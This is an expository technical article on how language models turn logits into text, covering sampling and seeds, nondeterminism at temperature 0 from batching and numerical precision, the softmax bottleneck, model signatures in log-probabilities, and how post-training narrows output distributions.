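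Users of many commercial models can't make these choices, because the company sets the decoding rule as well as the weights. The documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to different companies' models, warns that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets a non-default temperature or top-p. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted an error message stating that the model supports only a temperature of 1. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the settings but ignores them, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam.

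### Random numbers and the seed

Sampling seems to add something that the weights don't contain, since the same prompt gives a different answer each time. The Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that takes its name from the statistician Emil Gumbel, separates the part played by the weights from the part played by chance. For each token *i*, the program draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise:

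gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

It then adds the noise to the logits and takes the token with the highest total:

next token = the i with the largest zᵢ/T + gᵢ

Choosing the token with the highest zᵢ/T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln(uᵢ)) and each uᵢ is drawn independently and uniformly from (0, 1), selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. To prove this, we assign each token *i* a random time tᵢ = −ln(uᵢ) / exp(zᵢ/T), which follows an exponential distribution with rate exp(zᵢ/T). For independent exponential times, the probability that a given one is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. Since −ln(tᵢ) = zᵢ/T + gᵢ, the token with the shortest time is also the one with the highest total.

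Suppose the random numbers for "cold", "very" and the end marker are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50. The noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. At temperature 1, the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the program writes "very". At temperature 0.5, the same noise gives totals of 3.81, 3.50 and 0.37, so the program writes "cold". Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so the noise has to be larger to change which token ranks first. If a truncating rule has removed a token, the program sets its total to minus infinity and never writes it, whatever the noise is.

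In exact arithmetic, an answer is a deterministic function of the weights, the prompt, the decoding rule and a list of random numbers. Computers usually produce this list by a fixed calculation from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same list. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a given prompt can have at most that many different answers under a given decoding rule. That is fewer than the number of two-token sequences that can be formed from gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary.

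The noise has the same distribution for every token, prompt and model, so it contains no information about lakes or English. It selects one of the continuations in the tree and can't add a new one. Repeated sampling therefore can't produce an answer that the decoding rule excludes, whatever the seed.

Chance sometimes contributes a lot to the output. Selecting the answer "cold" at temperature 1 takes less than one bit of random information, because the weights already make it likely, but selecting one particular 100-token answer takes 100 bits if each token had a probability of one half. At an extremely high temperature, the selection of tokens is almost entirely random. A correct proof could still appear, as it could from random typing, but nobody would attribute it to the weights. The statement that randomness creates no continuations is therefore informative only when a truncation rule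 or a threshold ε has excluded those with negligible probability.

### Different answers at temperature 0

A model run at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though greedy choice uses no random numbers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic", and *GYROval* quotes a similar warning from Anthropic's documentation.

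*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the cause. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round the result of every addition. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A logit is a sum of thousands of products, and adding them in a different order can change its last digits.

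Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that the order of the additions depends on which of a graphics processor's (GPU's) many parallel cores finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation. The lab argues that the programs that compute a language model's logits almost never let the finishing order affect a sum. In its test, the same matrix multiplication gave an identical result 1,000 times in a row on a GPU.

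Results vary with the size of the batch, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum for one request. Doing the same in a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The calculation is deterministic for a given batch, but the batch's size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which users can't see or control.

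To measure the effect, the company gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the point where the text gives Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times, so the runs that continued with "Queens" must have split many more times afterwards.

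The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the weights, prompt and decoding rule were the same in both experiments. The fix made generation slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of the new software and 26 seconds with the standard software.

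### Numerical precision

Yuan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) measured how much the number format affects a model's output. Most services use 16-bit formats to save memory. BF16, the most common, has 7 bits for the digits of a number, while FP16 has 10 and the 32-bit format FP32 has 23. The team ran four models with greedy choice on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

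More than 90% of the answers that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave on one mathematics test differed between setups with BF16, compared with 2.2% with FP32. On AIME'24, a competition paper with 30 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across the setups was 9.15 percentage points with BF16, which is fewer than three problems, and zero with FP32. On the larger MATH500 test, the deviation was 1.04 points. Reasoning models are especially affected because their long answers give small differences more chances to change a token.

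In one case, two runs of the same model on the same question produced different answers. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Rounding differences had lowered the probability of "know" by about three points, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, chose "have" instead, and this led to a different answer.

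Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that near-ties are the main cause. They compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware, where repeated runs in either format gave the same text. Switching formats changed 49% to 100% of the answers, depending on the model and test. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, it changed 59 of 100 answers to mathematics problems. Where the texts first differed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases BF16 had rounded both to the same number. In the answers that agreed, the median gap at comparable points was about 5.9.

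Answers with different text can still produce the same result. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote computer code, only 26% of its answers were identical in the two formats, but 98% had the same outcome when the programs ran. On mathematics problems, 19% of the same model's answers changed between right and wrong. Du, Khan and colleagues reduced the disagreement by recomputing the output layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits nearly tied, which happened at about 1% of steps. This stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 or more.

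Rounding also affects sampling. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts through four models alongside varying groups of other prompts and measured the token probabilities directly. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax accounts for much of this difference. If rounding changes one logit by a small amount δ, its token's probability *p* changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01δ at *p* = 0.99. Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because when two tokens' noisy totals are nearly equal, a small change in the logits can change which one is larger.

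Rounding seems to have little effect on average accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME'24 problem, average accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points across setups. Each average covered 480 answers, and if each answer had an even chance of being right, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Rounding may therefore change which answers appear without changing how good they are overall.

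### What counts as the same input

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that defends variability in model outputs, asks whether the "input" in "same input, same output" should include the hardware, the software version and the other requests in the batch. The output is fixed if the input includes all of these, but on ordinary commercial services the weights and the prompt alone don't fix it, even at temperature 0.

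Rounding weakens the claim about possible outputs much less. It changes the answer mainly where the weights already give two tokens nearly equal probabilities, and plain sampling would often have picked either of them. Both "Queens" and "New York City" were likely continuations before any rounding. Du, Khan and colleagues cite Messina and Scotta, who call this effect a "background temperature", meaning that greedy choice on real hardware behaves like sampling at a temperature slightly above zero.

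The exact probabilities are less reliable, particularly for long answers. If rounding made each of 100 tokens 1% more probable, the whole answer would be 2.7 times as probable. In practice the errors partly cancel, but an answer whose probability is near the threshold ε could still be in the output set on one server and outside it on another.

Rounding can also make outputs impossible, because a computer can't store arbitrarily small positive numbers. In FP32, a token whose logit is more than about 104 below the top one gets a probability of exactly zero. A real program may therefore rule out some strings even when it samples without truncation.

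## Limits set by the output layer

The output layer limits which combinations of logits a model can produce, before any decoding rule excludes tokens. It computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state. In gpt-oss-20b, it computes 201,088 logits from a hidden state of 2,880 numbers, so the model cannot produce many combinations of logits. This limit follows from the shape of the layer's weight matrix and holds whatever values the weights take in training.

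### The softmax bottleneck

The effect is easiest to see with a hidden state of just one number, *h*. Each token's row of *W*, its token vector, is then also one number. Suppose these are 2 for "cold", 1 for "very" and 0 for the end marker, so that the logits are 2*h*, *h* and 0. For every value of *h*,

P(very)² = P(cold) × P(end marker)

At *h* = 1, both sides of the equation are about 0.060. No prompt can make this model give probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, because the left side would be 0.01 and the right side about 0.20. Training could produce different vectors, and so a different equation, but some equation would always hold. Distributions over three tokens form a two-dimensional set, since two of the probabilities determine the third, and varying the single number *h* traces only a curve through that set.

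If the hidden state *h* has *d* entries, the logits *Wh* are a sum of the *d* columns of *W*, each multiplied by one entry of *h*. Every list of logits the model can produce therefore lies in a subspace of at most *d* dimensions, inside a space that has one dimension per token. For gpt-oss-20b, the logits of 2,880 suitably chosen tokens would determine the hidden state, and from it the other 198,208 logits.

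Researchers usually state the limit as a bound on rank. The rank of a table is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Let *H* be a table whose columns are the hidden states for many different texts. The table of logits is *WH*, and its rank is at most *d* because all its columns are combinations of the same *d* columns of *W*. To turn logits into log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts one number per text:

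log pᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ − log(exp(z₁ⱼ) + exp(z₂ⱼ) + … + exp(z_Vⱼ))

where *i* is the token and *j* is the text. The subtracted numbers are the same for every token, so they form a table of rank 1. The table of log-probabilities therefore has a rank of at most *d* + 1.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) compared this bound with the rank of the true log-probabilities of language. If that rank is above *d* + 1, a model of width *d* must give the wrong distribution for at least one text, however good its other layers are. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that natural language has a high rank. For years, this argument was the main reason for thinking that the output layer limits language models.

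### Tokens that can never rank first

Some tokens can never have the highest logit. Take four tokens, A to D, and a hidden state of two numbers, *x* and *y*.

| Token | Vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | x |
| B | (−1, 1) | −x + y |
| C | (−1, −1) | −x − y |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 |

Half of A's logit plus a quarter of B's and a quarter of C's is always 0, which is D's logit. A weighted average can't be larger than all the numbers in it, so A, B or C always has a logit at least as high as D's. All four logits are equal when the hidden state is exactly (0, 0). For any other hidden state, at least one of the other tokens has a higher logit than D, so greedy decoding can choose D only at (0, 0).

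D can still be quite likely. Its probability is

P(D) = 1 / (1 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ(eʸ + e⁻ʸ))

which is largest at *y* = 0 and *x* = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. There D has a probability of 1/(1 + 2√2), about 0.26, while A has 0.37 and B and C have 0.18 each. Plain sampling would write D about a quarter of the time from this hidden state.

In general, a token can never rank first if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In the example, D lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C. A token whose vector lies outside the hull of the others ranks first for some hidden state. Adding a constant to a token's logit can allow it to rank first even if its vector lies inside the hull. If D's logit were always 1, for example, D would rank first whenever the hidden state was close to (0, 0).

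*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) uses a similar four-token picture and extends the question to complete rankings. Four tokens have 24 possible rankings. Each of the six pairs of tokens ties along a line through the origin, and these lines divide the plane into 12 sectors, each with its own ranking, so the other 12 rankings never occur. Except in special cases, the number of available rankings depends only on the vocabulary size and the width, while the weights determine which rankings are available. The same kind of count for gpt-oss-20b gives at most about 10²¹⁰⁰⁰ available rankings out of roughly 10⁹⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰.

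Excluded rankings are therefore extremely common, but tokens that can never rank first are rare. In 2020, David Demeter and colleagues found evidence of such tokens in small language models, though the effect began to fade as the width rose to 200. Grivas and colleagues then checked seven widely used language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and 143 translation models. For each token, they searched for a hidden state that would rank it first, using an exact method if a quick search failed. They found no tokens that could never rank first in the language models, but they did find some in 13 translation models, all from one collection of 32. Most of these tokens were single characters or meaningless fragments. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and the Russian for "preliminary", and a model can spell such words with other tokens.

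Tokens that can never get the highest logit are rare mostly because models are wide. A token's vector lies outside the hull of the others if it extends further than they do in any one direction, and a wider model has more directions. With 10,000 random vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens once the width passes about 30. Recent models are far wider than the ones they tested, so these tokens are probably rare in them too, although vocabularies have also grown. Someone without access to the weights can still look for these tokens, as *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains, because enough lists of the model's logits reveal the subspace that contains all such lists.

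### Distributions and strings

The output layer limits which probability distributions a model can produce much more than which strings it can produce. Unrestricted sampling excludes no strings, because a softmax never gives a token zero probability. Greedy decoding excludes every string containing a token that, like D, can never rank first. Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 makes D possible, because D ranks second when the hidden state is (0.35, 0).

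Other parts of the network may be more restrictive than the output layer. A hidden state that would make a certain token the most likely can be possible in theory, yet the earlier layers may never produce it for any prompt. Some distributions that the output layer can represent are also hard to bring about by prompting. Limits on strings can also come from the finite precision and bounded size of a network's internal numbers. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses these two properties to derive a cap on what greedy decoding can write.

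### Ellipse signatures

In nearly all current models, a normalisation step restricts the logits further. Just before the output layer, it rescales the hidden state, usually so that the average of its squared entries is 1. This puts every hidden state on the surface of a sphere. Multiplying each entry by a learned factor and then multiplying the result by *W* stretches and rotates the sphere, so the logits always lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipsoid. In the four-token example, normalisation would confine the hidden state to a circle of radius √2, and D's highest possible probability would fall from 0.26 to about 0.21.

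The exact ellipse depends on the weights, so a model's log-probabilities can identify it even when another model writes the same sentence. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, take the log-probabilities from a single step, reverse the final stretching and rotation, and check whether the result lies on the sphere. They tested this on outputs from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, first moving each model's outputs into the subspace of the model under comparison so that only the ellipse could distinguish them. The outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished the finished OLMo 2 from the last checkpoint saved before it, whose weights were slightly different.

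Forging the signature without the weights seems to require finding the ellipse from the model's outputs. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did this for a model with a million weights and a width of 64. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the width, and the computation grows with the sixth power. gpt-oss-20b is 45 times wider, so finding its ellipse would take about 8 billion times as much computation. The researchers call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable because they can't rule out a shortcut.

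### How much the bottleneck matters

The rank bound is certain, but it does not determine the size of the resulting errors. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even an output layer with random weights can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. The errors can then fall on unlikely tokens, which matter less and which truncation usually removes.

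*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that two dimensions are enough to give the top token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. Suppose all the token vectors are placed around a circle. None of them lies inside the convex hull of the others, and a hidden state that points in the direction of one token's vector gives that token the highest logit. Lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability towards 1. Such a model is mathematically possible but unusable, because with 201,088 vectors of length 1 around the circle, the hidden state would have to be about 20 billion units long for the top token's logit to exceed its neighbours' by 10.

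Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck harms the model mainly during training. For each text, the training program works out how every logit should change. To adjust the earlier layers, it has to compress this list of *V* corrections, called the gradient, into *d* numbers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models, the compression removed 95% to 99% of the gradient's size. This loss doesn't by itself prove harm, because no change to the hidden state could move the logits in the lost directions anyway. Two experiments provide stronger evidence.

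In one experiment, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion weights that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 performed as well after 700 million tokens of text as the model with rank 32 did after 11 billion, so it learned about 16 times as fast. However, an output layer of rank 32 can also represent fewer distributions, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

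The other experiment separates the limit on distributions from the compression of gradients. Godey and Artzi invented a language, SpamLang, in which every text is one symbol repeated over and over. Suitable weights exist for a vocabulary of any size, by the argument about two dimensions. A network of width 576 learned the language easily with about a thousand symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times in training. With 16,384 symbols it could continue a row of the same symbol correctly, but with 131,072 it wrote a jumble. Training didn't find the suitable weights, although the architecture allowed them. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) treats both the limit on distributions and the compression of gradients as properties of the standard output layer.

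*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the older hypothesis that natural text has too high a rank. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models, and counted which tokens followed each string. Izzo then fitted a table of logits to these counts, limiting its rank to 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. Only the rank was restricted, so each string could have any hidden state. The fit matched the counts far more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including one with 12 billion weights. On this sample, the output layer could have produced much better predictions than the models made.

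This is good evidence against the hypothesis in its strong form, but the sample is small. Izzo's fit could choose each of 84,000 hidden states separately, whereas a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training, and its earlier layers have to compute every hidden state from the text. A string with only one recorded continuation is also easy to fit, because all its probability is on one token. Izzo chose the sample to include many common strings, which have more varied continuations, but leaves open whether the low rank would persist in a much larger sample.

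### Truncation as a correction

The bottleneck may help to explain why truncation improves text. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, start from the possibility that a model gives some probability to tokens that could never follow the text. Suppose that the model never underestimates the log-probability of a token by more than δ. Each token then receives at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. The true probabilities sum to 1, so the tokens that can really occur receive at least e^(−δ) in total, and an impossible token receives at most

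1 − e^(−δ)

Keeping only the tokens above this threshold removes every impossible token, but the condition is hard to meet. A threshold of 0.01 is guaranteed to work only if the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than about 1%.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues developed a rule that also uses the table *W*, to keep more of the good but unlikely tokens that a threshold removes. Multiplying each token's vector in *W* by the token's probability and adding the results gives an average vector. If training has fully succeeded, the model's probabilities and the true ones give the same average, because otherwise a small change to the hidden state would lower the penalty. Many distributions share this average, but the output layer can represent only one of them. If all the distributions with that average give a token a positive probability, the rule keeps it, because the true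 distribution is one of them and so the token must be possible.

A toy example has three tokens, a hidden state of one number, and token vectors of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. The model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Probabilities of 0, 0.70 and 0.30 give nearly the same average token vector, so the first token's true probability may be zero. If no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's, a similar calculation shows that the other two tokens must have true probabilities above zero. The rule therefore rejects the first token, which the model gives 33%, and keeps the third, which it gives 17%. Top-k, top-p and min-p can't do this, because they never keep a token while dropping a more probable one.

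The gains on GPT-2 were modest. At settings close to greedy choice, the new rule scored 1.8 to 2.8 points out of 100 higher than an equally strict threshold rule on an automatic measure of similarity to human text. Human judges preferred its texts in 48% of comparisons and the threshold rule's in 47%. At looser settings, no rule was consistently best. The similarity score rose as the program used more of the information in *W*, which suggests that the bottleneck causes some of the errors, but Izzo's result suggests that much of the error comes from elsewhere. The threshold argument holds whatever causes the underestimates, because it depends only on their size.

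### Low rank over whole continuations

The rank bound applies to one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, ask whether something similar holds for whole continuations. Their extended logit matrix has a row for every history *h*, such as a prompt, and a column for every pair of a future *f* and a next token *z*. The entry is the logit of *z* after the history and the future together, minus the average logit at that point:

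L(h, (f, z)) = log P(z | h, f) − average over all tokens z′ of log P(z′ | h, f)

In the lake example, suppose the history is "The lake is", the future is "very" and the next token is "cold". The logits after "The lake is very" were 3 for "cold", 1 for "very" and 0 for the end marker. Their mean is 4/3, so the entry is 3 − 4/3, or about 1.67. A complete row is enough to sample continuations of its history.

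If the only future is the empty one, this is the ordinary table of logits, and the output layer keeps its rank at or below *d*. Longer futures remove that guarantee, because the earlier layers can combine the history and the future in complicated ways. If the rank were still exactly *r*, a list of *r* numbers could summarise any history, and each new token would update the list by a fixed linear rule. Golowich and colleagues proved that having such a list is equivalent to having rank *r*.

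They measured parts of this matrix in several models, including OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and kept 50 likely tokens for each future. A matrix's singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much of it lies along each of its independent directions. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the *i*-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536), and the pattern was much the same when they used only part of the data. In an untrained OLMo model with a billion weights, the exponent was about −0.374. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the pattern, which appeared early in training.

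The squares of the singular values have a finite sum only if the exponent is greater than ½. In that case, a fixed rank can approximate the matrix to a given accuracy, however large the matrix grows. But 0.536 is only just above ½. If the power law continued forever, a rank of about 8,600 would account for half of the sum, and 90% would take a rank of about 40 trillion. "Low rank" therefore means much lower than for an arbitrary matrix of the same size, and the rank could still be very large.

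*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn a copy of any model whose matrix is close enough to low rank. In a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, however, the average error fell only in proportion to r^(−0.1) as the rank *r* rose, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem requires the error to fall much faster than that.

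Golowich and colleagues generated continuations of a target prompt from the model's outputs on other prompts. They looked for coefficients that made a weighted sum of the other prompts' rows match the target's row. To generate each new token, they ran the 1-billion-weight OLMo model on each of the other prompts followed by the text so far, summed the logits using those coefficients, and sampled from the resulting distribution. Over 50 targets and continuations of 15 tokens, these distributions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. They were still closer when the other prompts were random sequences of tokens.

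When the researchers fitted the coefficients to next-token logits alone, the first new token was good but later ones were much worse. So the relations between prompts that last through a whole continuation go beyond those the output layer imposes at a single step. The experiment is evidence that a trained model's responses to different prompts are linearly related. It doesn't show that anyone could recover the target's continuations without first running the model on the target prompt, because the researchers found the coefficients by running it on that prompt followed by many different futures.

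## Mapping the likely outputs of one prompt

The number of possible answers to a prompt grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b allows about 10⁵³⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and keeping only three tokens at each step would still leave about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Most of the probability for the next token usually falls on a few tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) measured this with 153 prompts. In Google's Gemma models, the three most likely next tokens together held more than 90% of the probability on average, although Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same share. A small part of the tree of possible outputs can therefore hold much of the probability, at least for short answers. A map of that part is more useful if it also shows how much probability lies outside it.

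### The branching factor

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_V ln p_V)

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and ln *k* if *k* tokens are equally likely, so raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options. The first distribution in the lake example has three possible tokens and an entropy of 0.832. Since exp(0.832) is 2.30, the uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

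The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the entropies at each step, weighted by the probability of reaching that step. After "cold" or "very", the next distribution has an entropy of 0.524, and the program reaches that step with probability 0.910. The total is 0.832 + 0.910 × 0.524, or 1.309, and exp(1.309) is 3.70. The choice among the seven possible answers is therefore as uncertain as a choice among 3.7 equally likely ones.

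The branching factor spreads this total evenly over the *N* steps:

B = exp(H_total / N)

Equivalently, B^N is the effective number of answers. The lake example has two steps, so its branching factor is the square root of 3.70, or 1.92.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used this measure to compare base models with post-trained ones. A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so they sampled 50 answers to each prompt and averaged the entropy along them. For long answers, they estimated the average entropy by dividing the negative logarithm of the answer's probability by its length, N. At each step, the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability differs from the entropy by an amount that averages zero, whatever text came before. These differences are uncorrelated, so the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A typical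 long answer therefore has a probability of roughly B^(−N), if the entropy varies little from one sampled answer to another.

The estimates are somewhat too low. A small sample misses rare continuations. In a test with Llama 3, the estimated entropy kept rising as the number of samples went from 4 to 64. Yang and colleagues also sampled with top-p at 0.9, which removes the least likely tokens before the calculation. Comparisons between model families are unreliable because a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces spreads the same uncertainty over more steps.

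The branching factor is an average, so it also doesn't show where the choices occur. It is 2 for a tree with two equally likely tokens at each of two steps, and also for a tree with four equally likely tokens at the first step and only one possible token at the second.

### How post-training narrows the distribution

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark), news articles, stories, writing tasks with banned words, and prompts made of random characters. The branching factor of the base models was roughly two to five times that of the post-trained versions. The gap was often widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its post-trained version. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt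 did.

Models differ in which stage of post-training lowers the branching factor most. When OLMo 2 models wrote stories, instruction tuning lowered the 7-billion-weight model's branching factor by 42.3% and preference fine-tuning lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-weight model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In another series of models, instruction tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and two methods of preference training then each lowered it to 2.17.

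The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of some answers with random tokens and let the models continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as each model added its own text. This is good evidence that the decline comes largely from the model conditioning on its own output, since only the beginning of the text had changed. Post-training lowers the branching factor throughout the answer and makes its early fall steeper.

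A narrow distribution should make the decoding rule matter less, because there are fewer alternatives to pick from. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU science and mathematics questions under a strict and a loose setting.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, no truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 78.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 63.0 | 50.5 |
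| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0 | 37.0 |

As expected, the post-trained models lost less accuracy than the base models. But the smaller post-trained model still lost a fifth of its score, so the decoding rule still matters. The branching factor also predicts consistency only roughly. At the strict setting, it was 1.28 for the post-trained 70B model and 1.31 for the base model, but the standard deviation of accuracy with single answers was 16 points for the post-trained model and 28 for the base model.

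Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. They had the Llama 3 70B base model write answers, with a small post-trained model supplying one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. The branching factor fell quickly. This fits their hypothesis, but it shows only that a base model will follow a narrow path once another model has put it on one. Researchers separately dispute whether reinforcement learning can add correct solutions that the base model lacks.

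A low branching factor still leaves a huge number of answers. At 1.2 per step, a 100-token answer has about 80 million effective alternatives, compared with about 10¹⁰⁸ at 12 per step. Post-training reduces the choice at each step, but it doesn't always reduce the number of likely answers, because that number also depends on length. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that base models often write shorter answers than post-trained ones. For example, a base model with a branching factor of 2 and 50-token answers has about 10¹⁵ effective answers, while a post-trained model with a branching factor of 1.2 and 400-token answers has about 5 × 10³¹. The paper proposes a measure called Canopy Entropy that takes length into account, and reports that entropy per token varies less over long answers in fine-tuned models than in base models.

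### Tokens where answers fork

Many of those answers differ only in wording. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the choices that change the result. The method starts from one answer and tests the alternatives at every token. The paper applies it to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions each.

The model first writes an answer, called the base path, by choosing the most probable token at each step. At each position, the program lists up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. For each listed token, it substitutes that token for the original, discards the rest of the answer and samples 30 new endings. A second language model extracts the final answer from each ending. This gives an outcome distribution for each token, and their average, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is the outcome distribution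 for the position.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens. One has a probability of 0.7 and leads to "yes" 90% of the time, and the other has a probability of 0.3 and leads to "yes" 10% of the time. Before the program picks a token, the probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. If it picks the more likely token, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.9. Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative greatly changes the outcome distribution.

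One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the model was most likely to give the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The 34th token was "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. In a physics problem, the outcome depended on a single digit, which had a 54% chance of being 9 and a 29% chance of being 8. A harder case to predict came in an arithmetic problem, where an opening parenthesis that introduced an unnecessary detail changed the most likely final answer.

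If the outcome is uncertain at the start of an answer, the outcome distribution has to change along the way, because the outcome is certain by the end. For example, if a prompt has two equally likely outcomes, the probability of each must go from one half to 0 or 1. Under the forking hypothesis, much of this change often happens at a single token. Bigelow and colleagues tested this by using a statistical model to look for sudden, lasting shifts in the distribution along the base path.

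They also calculated a survival probability, the chance that sampling would get through the whole answer without picking a token that sharply changes the outcome distribution. If *h* is the probability of picking such a token at one position, the survival probability is

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

(The formula printed in the paper is one minus the product of the *h* values, which would rise with length, but the paper's falling curves fit the formula given here.) Even a 1% risk at each of 150 tokens leaves a survival probability of 22%.

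| Task | Answers with a sudden shift | Average survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a flipped coin | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stories with two permitted endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The coin task has no sudden shifts, but its survival probability is only 0.20. A shift shows up only if it occurs on the base path, whereas the survival probability also counts tokens that the model could have picked but didn't. An answer can therefore look settled even though sampling would probably have left its path.

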